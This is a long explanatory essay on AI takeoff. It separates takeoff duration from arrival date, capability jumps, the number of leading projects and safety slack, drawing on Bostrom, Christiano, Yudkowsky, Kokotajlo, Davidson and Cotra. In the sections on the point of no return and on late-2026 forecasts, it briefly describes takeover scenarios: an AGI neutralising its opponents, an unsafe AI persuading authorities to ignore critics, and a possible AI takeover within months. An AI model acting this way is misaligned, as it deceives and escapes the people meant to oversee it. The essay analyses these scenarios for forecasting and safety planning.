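# Slow and fast AI takeoff: telling speed apart from arrival date, continuity, the number of leaders and slack

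## What people have meant by slow and fast takeoff

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI roughly as capable as people to AI far beyond them, and the changes in the world that come with it. People who work on AI safety have long disagreed about whether a slow or a fast takeoff would be safer, and a common claim is that "slow takeoff is safer because we get more time."

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at almost every cognitive task. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Much of the worry about takeoff is that someone will build superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, so time matters a great deal to both sides.

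But "more time" can mean at least five things. It can mean that years, not weeks, will separate AGI from superintelligence, so that governments and researchers can act in between. It can mean that AGI is still a long way off, a misreading of "slow" that the forum writer Raemon complains about in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. It can mean more warning, since if capability climbs in small steps, people will meet weak versions of a dangerous ability before strong ones. It can mean that rivals have time to catch up or push back, as long as no single project gets far ahead. Or it can mean that the leading project can stop for some months to work on safety and still be first. Any of these claims can be true while another is false.

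### Elapsed time and economic growth

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He measured takeoff as the time a system takes to go from roughly human-level intelligence to strong superintelligence, meaning vastly more intelligent than all of present-day humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He chose these ranges based on what people could do in each. A slow takeoff gives institutions time to respond and lets engineers test each more powerful system in turn. In a fast one, people hardly have time to react, and the outcome depends greatly on what happens inside the one project where the takeoff occurs.

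Bostrom also offered a simple formula for the speed:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, first because success would attract money and then because the AI would do a growing share of the work. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also falls, intelligence grows even faster. For these reasons he thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

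Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a different test in 2018. On his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year, and fast otherwise. He added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before the first two-year doubling, and so on. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise every takeoff with a one-year doubling would count as slow, because output would also double over any four-year interval containing that year.

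A slow takeoff in this sense is still very fast by ordinary standards. To double in four years, the economy would have to grow by about 19 percent a year on average. At 3 percent a year, close to the recent pace of the world economy, doubling takes more than two decades. Christiano expected weaker AI systems to transform the economy before anyone built powerful AGI, so that by the time AGI arrived, everyone would be able to see that something enormous was happening.

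His definition therefore concerns the order of events. If world output doubles between 2030 and 2034, takeoff counts as slow whether the first one-year doubling follows in 2035 or in 2060. The definition also doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence, so it cannot fix how much time passes between them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares the two definitions and observes that they can diverge when capability rises quickly inside laboratories before deployment.

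People who agree on every event in a takeoff can still disagree about whether it was slow or fast, because Christiano's and Bostrom's definitions can classify the same history differently. In one possible history, AI systems below human level spread through the economy and double its output in four years, and then a laboratory builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent within a week. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition and fast by Bostrom's. In another, the climb from AGI to superintelligence takes thirty years, but regulators keep nearly all of the new systems out of use until the end, when their release doubles output within a year. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition and slow by Bostrom's.

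### How far the usage has spread

By 2020 there were many more definitions. When Matthew Barnett asked people what they meant by "slow" or "fast," he kept finding that it wasn't what he had assumed, and he collected about a dozen definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. Several have little to do with speed.

The oldest dispute on the list is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky described a hard takeoff, informally called "FOOM," in which a single AI quickly becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control. He proposed that this would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and the improved AI does the same again, though he later held that FOOM did not depend on this mechanism. Hanson objected that no one project, or small set of projects, was likely to pull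 so far ahead of everyone else. People came to call his position "slow takeoff," though his objection was to how concentrated the growth would be rather than how fast. Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double within months, and Barnett warns against reading him as expecting slow growth.

Other entries define takeoff differently. Eric Drexler pictures research improving a large collection of specialised AI services as a whole, with no single system rewriting itself. Tobias Baumann would measure how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of world economic activity rises, either in calendar time or relative to the pace of economic or social change. In Barnett's own "continuous takeoff", capability roughly follows the path that past progress would lead people to expect. He also uses "no takeoff" for the view that economic growth never accelerates to a very high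 level, which neither of Christiano's two labels fits well. Barnett reports that some critics of Bostrom would replace calendar time with the amount of work needed to align the systems, which is closer to what safety researchers care about but much harder to measure.

The *AI takeoff* entry on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate has taken place, defines a hard takeoff as a fast, abrupt and local increase in capability. This definition combines duration ("fast"), the shape of the curve ("abrupt") and the number of projects taking part ("local"). Bostrom was not consistent about how short a takeoff must be to count as fast. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts how likely it was that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow human-level AI within two years, and within thirty. The median answers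 were 10 percent and 75 percent. Müller and Bostrom called the 10 percent figure a low probability for a "fast takeoff," although two years is moderate by the definition in Bostrom's book.

### Five variables

Takeoff duration is the calendar time between a stated start and a stated end of the takeoff. Outside quotations, "slow" and "fast" below refer only to this duration. Authors place the endpoints differently, so each use needs to state them. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, starts takeoff at an AI that can replace a leading project's whole coding staff. It ends takeoff at an AI that, on virtually all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional. Both points probably come earlier than Bostrom's, since a system could write all of a company's code and still fall short of AGI, and could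 beat every individual expert without surpassing humanity as a whole. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) ends takeoff at a system more capable than large organisations of people.

The arrival date is the calendar date on which the takeoff begins. Forecasts of it are called timelines. Like duration, it depends on the choice of starting point, so forecasts for an automated coder and for AGI are not forecasts of the same date.

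A jump, or discontinuity, is a single step in capability much larger than the earlier trend would predict for the same period. Katja Grace, a researcher who has studied sudden advances in many technologies, measures the size of a jump in years of past progress. If scores on a test had been rising by four points a year and one new system added forty, that would be a ten-year jump. The figure depends on the test and on how one extends the old trend, which Grace treats as a matter of judgement.

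The number of leaders is the number of projects close enough to the front that any of them could be first. The situation is unipolar if there is one leader and multipolar if there are several. The number can change during a takeoff. Four companies may be level at the start and one may dominate by the end, so a claim about the number of leaders needs a date.

A project's lead is how far ahead of the next project it is, in calendar time. Slack is the part of that lead that the front project can and will spend on safety without another project overtaking it. A company that is nine months ahead but will spend only one of those months on safety has one month of slack, and a company level with its rivals has none, however long the takeoff lasts.

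### Rice's comparison of scenarios

Issa Rice's table, *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, separates some of these questions. It scores each author's scenario on whether the world changes significantly before AI crosses the critical threshold of capability, whether there is an intelligence explosion (accelerating progress caused by AI improving AI), whether there is a discontinuity, and whether one project gains a decisive strategic advantage (enough superiority to impose its will on everyone else). The question marks below are Rice's.

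| Scenario | Large changes beforehand | Intelligence explosion | Discontinuity | Decisive strategic advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hanson | Yes | No? | No | No |
| Drexler | Yes | No? | No | No? |

Rice gives Christiano, whose scenario is called "slow takeoff," the same answer as Yudkowsky on the intelligence explosion. This fits Christiano's own writing, which says such an explosion seems very likely to him. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about what comes before it and whether one project gets far ahead of the others. Rice's "No?" for Hanson is less well supported. Hanson accepts that an economy built on AI would grow faster than today's and disputes only that one system would outgrow the rest of the world, and Rice admits being unsure how Hanson's scenario really differs from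 Christiano's.

The most useful comparison is between Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project. Their scenarios differ only in the last column. Both have a world already changed by AI, an intelligence explosion and no discontinuity, but in Kokotajlo's, one project ends up dominant because he thinks a modest lead can be enough. Both men describe a slow takeoff if the term means that there is no jump, but only Christiano does if it means that power stays spread among several projects. An argument that slow takeoff is safe because rivals keep each other in check would therefore not apply to Kokotajlo's scenario.

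Rice's entries are rough, and according to a note in the table, Kokotajlo's row ought to be split because he has more than one scenario in mind. A bigger problem is that Rice defines a discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than everyone else in the world combined, which mixes the size of a step with the number of leaders. If several laboratories made the same large jump in the same month, there would be no discontinuity by that definition. Rice also finds Kokotajlo's combination a little unstable, because a project with a decisive advantage could probably produce a discontinuity soon afterwards, and suggests asking first whether anyone gains the advantage and then whether a discontinuity led to it. The table has no columns for duration, arrival date or slack, so Christiano and Kokotajlo could disagree by years about how long the transition takes, or when it starts,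 and the table would look the same.

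## How long the transition lasts and when it begins

People often confuse a takeoff's duration with its arrival date because both affect how long humanity has to prepare. Three hypothetical scenarios illustrate the difference.

| World | AGI | Superintelligence | Duration of takeoff | Years from 2026 to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year | 2028 | 2038 | 10 | 12 |
| Six-year | 2028 | 2034 | 6 | 8 |
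| One-year | 2036 | 2037 | 1 | 11 |

The ten-year and six-year takeoffs are both slower than the one-year takeoff, and both begin eight years before it. The ten-year takeoff ends later than the one-year takeoff, but the six-year takeoff ends earlier, so people in the six-year world meet superintelligence three years sooner than people in the one-year world.

Which world gives more time depends on what someone wants the time for. An alignment researcher who can learn only by experimenting on AGI does best in the ten-year world and worst in the one-year world. A legislature that wants laws in force before AGI exists has ten years in the one-year world and only two in each of the others. A mathematician whose alignment work doesn't require experiments on AGI can use every year until superintelligence, so she has more time in the one-year world than in the six-year world. *Short timelines and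 slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for accepting an early start in exchange for a longer takeoff.

### Christiano's "sooner" and Yudkowsky's reply

Christiano wrote in 2018 that people mainly disagreed about what happens before superintelligence, and that slow takeoff therefore seems to mean that "AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner." He thought this mattered for strategy. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he said he was imagining people carrying out their plans for AGI in a world already in upheaval. He thought others were imagining a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

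His claim is easiest to see on a graph where a slow and a fast takeoff reach superintelligence on the same date. The slow curve is higher at every date before then, because it starts climbing early while the fast curve stays low and then rises steeply. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Davidson on takeoff speeds* concludes that a "slow takeoff" is in some sense necessarily faster than a "fast" one.

Yudkowsky rejected the graph. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, he called the phrasing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from the present, even if they come earlier relative to superintelligence. He said nobody can hold fixed the date when superintelligence becomes reachable while changing the kind of takeoff, because that date depends on what one believes about how capability grows. On the graph he considered correct,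 the slow curve begins to rise shortly before the fast one peaks and reaches its own peak later.

Christiano and Yudkowsky can each be right about his own graph, because the answer depends on whether the takeoffs being compared share an end date or a start date. If a ten-year takeoff and a one-year takeoff both end in 2037, the slow one begins in 2027, nine years before the fast one. If both begin in 2028, the slow one ends in 2038, nine years after the fast one. Christiano's graph is useful for asking what the last years before superintelligence will be like. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger when the graph is used to compare two people's forecasts, because people who disagree about takeoff seldom agree on the date of superintelligence.

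### Whether a gradual takeoff brings AGI nearer

The forum post *For every choice of AGI difficulty* argues that if AGI is equally hard to build either way, it will arrive earlier in a gradual takeoff than in a sudden one. It calls a takeoff "gradual" if it passes Christiano's four-year test and "sudden" if it fails. In a gradual takeoff, AI systems well short of AGI are useful enough to speed up AI research, attract money and computing power, and free workers from other jobs to join the field. In a sudden takeoff, AI is of little use until it crosses some threshold, so researchers have to make most of the progress toward AGI without its help.

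Suppose AGI needs twenty years of research at the unaided pace. In the sudden case, it takes twenty years. In the gradual case, researchers might work at the unaided pace for eight years, at double the pace for the next four, and at four times the pace for one more. They would then complete the same twenty years of research (8 + 8 + 4) in thirteen years.

The post originally made its claim "all else being equal," and a commenter objected that nobody can say what the "else" is. Any two histories with different takeoffs also differ in many other ways. One could hold fixed total research effort, only human research effort, or how people decide where to put their resources. If total effort includes the work AI does, holding it fixed removes the speed-up that the argument relies on. The author agreed that "holding AGI difficulty fixed" was better wording and changed the title.

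Another commenter argued that holding the difficulty constant isn't enough either. Suppose that, without help from AI, AGI would arrive in twenty years in both the sudden and gradual cases. Help from weaker systems then brings AGI sooner in the gradual case, in ten years in the commenter's example. But suppose instead that AI half as hard to build as AGI would arrive in twenty years in both cases. In the sudden case, AGI arrives at the same time, because the second half of the work takes no time. In the gradual case, AGI would take thirty years without help and twenty-five with it, which is still later than in the sudden case. As in the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, which case reaches AGI first depends on which point the two histories share.

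Another comment points out that the speed-up disappears if AI research in the sudden case already has all the money and people it can use. The mechanism is still plausible, and it is a reason to expect useful early systems to make AGI arrive sooner. But a belief in gradual takeoff isn't enough to infer an early date, as the post itself says. Someone who thinks every improvement in AI is hard to make will expect a gradual takeoff and late AGI, while someone who thinks explosive growth needs little capability may expect a sudden takeoff soon.

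### Complaints about the word "slow"

In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, asked people to stop calling smooth takeoff "slow." He had long taken "slow takeoff" to mean one that lasts longer. He suspected that the confusion arose because Christiano, who popularized the term, happened to expect both smoother growth and later AGI. Arnold weakly expected smooth takeoffs to be quicker on average, because AI would contribute to its own development throughout. He worried that policymakers would take "slow" to mean that AGI was far off, and he proposed "smooth" and "sharp," or "soft" and "hard," instead.

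He makes a small mistake in equating a longer takeoff with what people now call long timelines. In the ten-year world, the takeoff is long but the timeline is short. His replacement words also describe whether capability jumps, not how fast it grows, and smooth growth can still be very steep.

Some commenters defended the old usage, in which "slow" and "fast" describe the slope of the curve. One compared driving from Los Angeles to New York on Monday with flying there on Friday. The driver may arrive first, but it would be odd to call the flight slower. Another replied that if a friend asks how soon you can be in New York, "the fastest flight" normally means the one that lands first, and that people talking about AI are nearly always asking how soon. The first commenter conceded that listeners could easily be confused in that setting. The slope reading is still a sound way to describe takeoff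 itself.

A different commenter thought that any pair of opposite terms carried too little information, since "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. The commenter preferred to specify a start and an end and give a number for the time between them. The interval they cared most about starts when senior government officials realize that AGI is approaching and ends when AI systems acting together could first take over the world. Governments could take unprecedented action during that period, so its length matters to anyone planning such action.

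### Where the clock starts and stops

The same takeoff can have different durations depending on which start and end points are used. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has modelled takeoff speeds, measures from when AI could automate 20 percent of jobs to when it could automate all of them, as *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains. "Could" means that the AI is capable enough, even if companies haven't yet adapted it to the work. Davidson's period therefore ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. If AI took five years to get from 20 percent of jobs to all of them, and then became superintelligent in a week, Davidson would record a five-year takeoff and Bostrom a one-week takeoff.

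Kokotajlo has argued against using economic growth to time the transition. He thinks the date that matters for safety is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point may come years before growth picks up. Rising AI capability leads to both, but they may depend on different abilities and follow them after different delays. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheap, and companies have to design products, build factories and displace established firms. Gaining political power may require less. A single very capable system could advise a faction even if it cost a million dollars a day to run, and an AI with unsafe aims might only have to persuade the authorities to keep ignoring its critics. Kokotajlo also imagines rival powers hoarding their best AI instead of selling it, which would keep growth low.

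Kokotajlo's historical parallel is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output still seemed to be on its old trend, and growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. A commenter answered that European growth was already unusual by 1700. The population of what is now the United Kingdom grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries, both high rates compared with earlier millennia. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened the example's support for his case. He had claimed only that growth is a poor guide to when the point of no return comes, not that this point must come before growth speeds up.

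Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He expects world output to stay near its trend until the end, because regulation and institutions hold back the use of new technology. He told Christiano that people can already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the time is "bureaucratic time."

If Kokotajlo is right, people could be unable to change the outcome for much of a long takeoff. Suppose that in the ten-year world the point of no return falls in 2030, two years after AGI arrives and eight years before superintelligence. People then have only those first two years to act.

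In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government takes over its country's main computing centres, and a company working with the government builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI soon neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, and world output doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year. This takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's test, even though people lost control early.

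Kokotajlo would rather define a slower takeoff by what happens before the point of no return: smaller failures that serve as warnings, a variety of AI systems, widespread concern about the risk, progress spread over many projects, and general upheaval. These conditions are closer to what people want from a slow takeoff, but a six-month takeoff could meet all five, so they can't replace a measure of duration.

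### Progress in physical technology

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, suggests measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology. Her baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved things like batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft over the past twenty years. She supposes that AI becomes able to do all of their intellectual work in 2028, and asks how many years of progress at the baseline pace those fields will make in each calendar year afterwards.

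People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will first improve itself for some months, with little visible change in physical technology. Then, within months, weeks or days, they expect it to produce inventions that would have taken people centuries. People who hold the view that Cotra calls slow think AI can't improve itself so quickly until machines have also automated the physical side of AI development. They expect more gradual progress with earlier physical effects, but still think the world will become unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics of AI risk think automated science will make research only modestly faster, or will just keep it from slowing down.

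All of these people can agree that AGI will arrive in 2028. Cotra writes that ten years ago, arguments about AI risk were often about when AGI would arrive, while today even many sceptics give dates within ten years. She suspects that these sceptics combine an early date for AGI with a very late date for AI transforming the physical world, so the old dispute about timelines has become a dispute about takeoff. Part of the gap may come from the word "AGI". Cotra thinks the people with the very earliest dates tend to mean something milder by it, which makes the takeoff that follows look longer.

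Her measure is based on what AI does in the world, so nobody has to decide how capable a superintelligence must be. For the same reason, it can miss a period in which AI becomes far more capable inside a laboratory before any of its inventions are used outside it. Kokotajlo's objection therefore applies here too, since the point of no return could fall within that period.

In a footnote, Cotra adds that although she drew the different takeoffs from the same starting date, people who expect a slower takeoff will probably also expect AGI later. This is compatible with the claim that gradual takeoff brings AGI nearer, because that claim applies when the difficulty of AGI is held fixed, while Cotra is comparing views that differ on how difficult it is. If progress in AI is harder than people think, both reaching AGI and advancing beyond it will take longer.

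Slower progress can both delay a takeoff and lengthen it, as a calculation by the AI Futures Project shows. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, had takeoff run from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. If everything continued at that pace, they calculated, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, lasting about a year and a half instead of one. By July 2026, with more data, their preliminary estimate of the pace had risen to about 75 percent.

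### Evidence from late 2026 on the rate of progress

The most detailed recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

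The size of the acceleration is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the data include models from other companies. It also depends on whether the data include models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress took a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate.

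Faster progress before AGI brings the arrival date closer, but it is much weaker evidence about how long the transition lasts, which depends on the pace after AGI. Suppose getting from AGI to superintelligence requires ten years of progress at the old pace. If progress stays at twice that pace, the transition takes five years. If the pace starts at twice the old one and doubles every year, the transition takes two and a half years. If progress falls back to the old pace, the transition takes ten years. All three cases are consistent with what METR measured in October 2026.

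Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much help from AI the doubling would require. Capability grows with training compute and with better algorithms. Since growth in training compute had not sped up, all the extra speed had to come from algorithms, which Cotra estimates would need to improve two to three times as fast as before. She assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms, so that with experimental compute unchanged, algorithmic progress rises only as the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling that progress would then take four to nine times the labour, or perhaps ten times once she allows for good ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

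Because ideas get harder to find, AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold progress at its doubled pace. But each improved model can contribute more than the last. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The length of the takeoff therefore depends on whether the acceleration compounds, which METR's headline figure cannot test.

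In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) examines that condition by asking whether AI's improvement of itself would speed up over time even if computing power stayed fixed. For that to happen, better models have to provide more research labour, the labour has to produce more useful research, and the research has to produce better models. He now thinks that the supply of labour grows much faster with better models than he had believed. He only slightly changed his view of how much the extra labour helps, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit it. The doubling at Anthropic is evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster, but computing power could still cap progress at several times today's pace. If the cap were five times the old pace, the ten years of progress in the example above would take at least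 two years. Davidson updated strongly towards earlier dates and moderately towards an intelligence explosion, which he thinks "could still go either way."

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew a bolder conclusion from the same report. They forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. If both arrive in 2027, less than a year will separate them. These forecasts bear on how long the transition lasts, but they rest on models of how automation feeds back into progress. The group's earlier model gave less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration they now infer from METR's report.

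In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term here covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Because he named a cause of the progress but didn't measure its rate, his remark is even less informative about the duration of takeoff than METR's estimate.

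Christiano's own forecast has changed considerably. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months. World output has not been growing fast enough to double over four years by then. If a takeover came on that schedule and a one-year doubling of output followed, the takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's 2018 test. The point of no return would also have come before the growth, as Kokotajlo warned it might.

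### Forecasts and targets for the arrival date

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has for years put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50 percent. This forecast is about when AGI arrives, and it is equally consistent with superintelligence arriving in 2028 or in 2038. If Legg sets a lower bar for AGI than other people do, takeoff will start earlier and last longer by his definition than by theirs, even if they all agree about what will happen.

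OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company's target is weaker evidence about the date than a forecast would be. This target also concerns a different milestone, closer to the one from which the AI Futures Project starts measuring the transition. If OpenAI met it, the time remaining until superintelligence would still be unknown, but observers could begin to measure how much faster AI research goes when AI does most of it.

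## Jumps in capability and the length of the transition

Two takeoffs can begin and end on the same dates even though capability climbs steadily in one and leaps in the other.

### Measuring a jump

Grace measures a jump in years of earlier progress, a method that comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), her research group's survey of past technologies. The researchers also subtract the time that passed. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new device now reaches 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken a hundred years. They took five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers recorded jumps of ten years or more and called those of at least a hundred years "large." They called a jump "robust" if they judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

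AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to the price of books. Twenty contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and twelve contained one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all of the large robust jumps, among them the first nuclear weapons and the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably rarer in technology generally. They found no ten-year jump in either of the two AI trends they checked: the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018, and error rates in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. For the contest, though, the earlier trend covered only two years. AI Impacts considers a jump on the way to AGI quite unlikely by default, and finds the arguments for treating AI as an exception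 unconvincing.

The size of a jump can depend heavily on which trend one extends. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts it about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But the sizes of British warships, which she used for comparison, fit an accelerating curve better, and on that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. The size of a jump also depends on the metric. The telegraph cable of 1858 was a jump of about 2,000 years for a message of 140 characters, but a ship was still faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

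Some jumps come from steady progress crossing a threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that ocean liners reached around 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it had been able to cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, but none had the range to cross without stopping until 1919, when the first to do so averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Years of gradual improvement in aeroplane speed showed up in the transatlantic record all at once. Grace notes that anyone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles.

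A jump can also be the start of a faster trend. In 1987, researchers found a material that loses all electrical resistance at over 90 kelvin, which raised the temperature record for superconductors by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. Around the same time, the record's rate of increase went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. A forecaster who recorded only the jump would have missed this faster rate, which mattered more for later progress.

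### A fast takeoff without a jump, and a slow one with a jump

Suppose AI capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. However many of these periods one adds together, the total never reaches 24 months. If capability starts at 1, its level after t months is

capability = 24 / (24 − t)

This gives a capability of 2 at month 12, 4 at month 18 and 8 at month 21. Mathematically, capability passes every finite level before month 24. Real systems would run into physical limits, but if superintelligence required a thousandfold improvement, the takeoff would last just under two years, and the tenth and last doubling would take about 17 hours.

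This curve has no jump, because each doubling comes when the earlier ones would lead people to expect it. A careless observer could still record a jump if she assumed that capability would keep doubling every 12 months and tested it only at month 12 and just after the tenth doubling. She would find nine doublings in about a year. They should have taken nine years at her assumed rate, so she would report an eight-year jump.

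A takeoff can include a jump and still be slow. Suppose AI has been improving by ten points a year on some scale, and superintelligence lies 200 points above AGI. Soon after AGI arrives, a single new system gains fifty points, which would have taken five years at the earlier rate. Progress then returns to ten points a year, and the remaining 150 points take fifteen years. The jump has shortened the transition from twenty years to fifteen, but the transition is still more than seven times as long as in the smooth takeoff above.

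AI Impacts would not have recorded this jump, since it falls below the ten-year threshold. But five years is a long time in AI. Five years ago, in December 2021, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT.

### Martin and Eth's three questions

Martin and Eth, in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), built these distinctions into a model of the risks from advanced AI. They ask whether there will be an intelligence explosion, whether capability will jump at about the time AGI arrives for reasons other than self-improvement, and how fast the economy will grow once AGI has matured as a technology. (They call AGI "high-level machine intelligence," meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant mental work.) Their definition of a jump, unlike the one in Rice's table, doesn't depend on how far one project is ahead of the others.

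In their model, AI research done by AI leads to an explosion if three conditions hold. Further improvements must not become much harder to find, intelligence must not have a ceiling just above the human level, and progress must depend mainly on intelligence rather than on physical processes that nobody can speed up. An explosion could also come through hardware, if AI systems design better chips that allow more AI systems to run and design still better chips. Neither process has to begin with a jump, and either could start after a period of slower growth.

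Capability could jump without self-improvement if the other parts of AGI are of little use until a final one is added. Martin and Eth give the example of copying a human brain in software, where getting 99 percent of the way to a working copy probably yields far less than 99 percent of the brain's abilities. A jump could also happen if only a few breakthroughs remain, so that each brings AGI much closer, or if capability suddenly starts to rise more steeply with computing power. In their account, unused computing power would enlarge a jump but would not be enough to cause one.

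They summarise four views as follows.

| View | Intelligence explosion | Jump without self-improvement | Economic growth after AGI matures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Accelerates with no significant doublings on the way |
| Christiano | Yes | No | Accelerates, with complete doublings of about a year on the way |
| Hanson | No | No | Doubles every few weeks or months |
| Sceptic | No | No | Doubles every few years or more slowly |

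Hanson and the sceptic give the same answers to the first two questions but disagree greatly about growth, so the absence of both a jump and an explosion does not imply ordinary growth. The 24-month takeoff above has an explosion without a jump, as in Christiano's row. The fifteen-year takeoff has a jump without an explosion, a combination that none of the four expects.

The model's answers about growth are its weakest part. Martin and Eth assume that if AI capability explodes, economic growth does too. If capability doesn't explode, they start from how much growth sped up after the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which would suggest an economy that doubles every few days or weeks. They then adjust for how hard AI is to improve. They acknowledge that regulation and slow politics could make growth much slower than this. Because the model ties growth so closely to capability, it is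 easy to miss the danger Kokotajlo describes, that people could lose control while growth is still ordinary.

### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson's 2023 model is the best-known attempt to quantify a fast takeoff without jumps. It measures AI by "effective compute," the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive work would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of it, weighted by economic value. He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year in that period, and perhaps a hundredfold. Closing the gap would take almost six years at the lower rate and two years at the higher one.

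The growth accelerates because AI does more and more of the research. Davidson expected AI at the 20 percent level to make AI research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast, and later systems to speed it up further. In his simulations, automation shortened the period by a factor of about 2.5. He gave a 50 percent chance that the period would last less than three years, a 25 percent chance of less than one year, and a 20 percent chance of more than ten. He expected superintelligence within another year.

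These figures show that steep growth doesn't require a jump. They aren't evidence against jumps, because Davidson assumed continuous growth in the model and left out most ways capability could jump. Outside the model, he put the chance of a jump of more than ten years around the human level at about 6 percent. Allowing for jumps made him think a very fast takeoff was somewhat more likely.

Davidson's dates now look late. In 2023 he thought AGI unlikely before 2030, and in his central scenario AI took over much of AI research around 2040. After METR's report on Anthropic, he moved strongly towards earlier dates. Kokotajlo had already run Davidson's model with different settings in 2023, assuming that AGI would need far less training, that the gap to close was 100-fold instead of 10,000-fold, and that returns to software research would be twice as high. With those settings, progress in the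 model became explosive in mid-2028.

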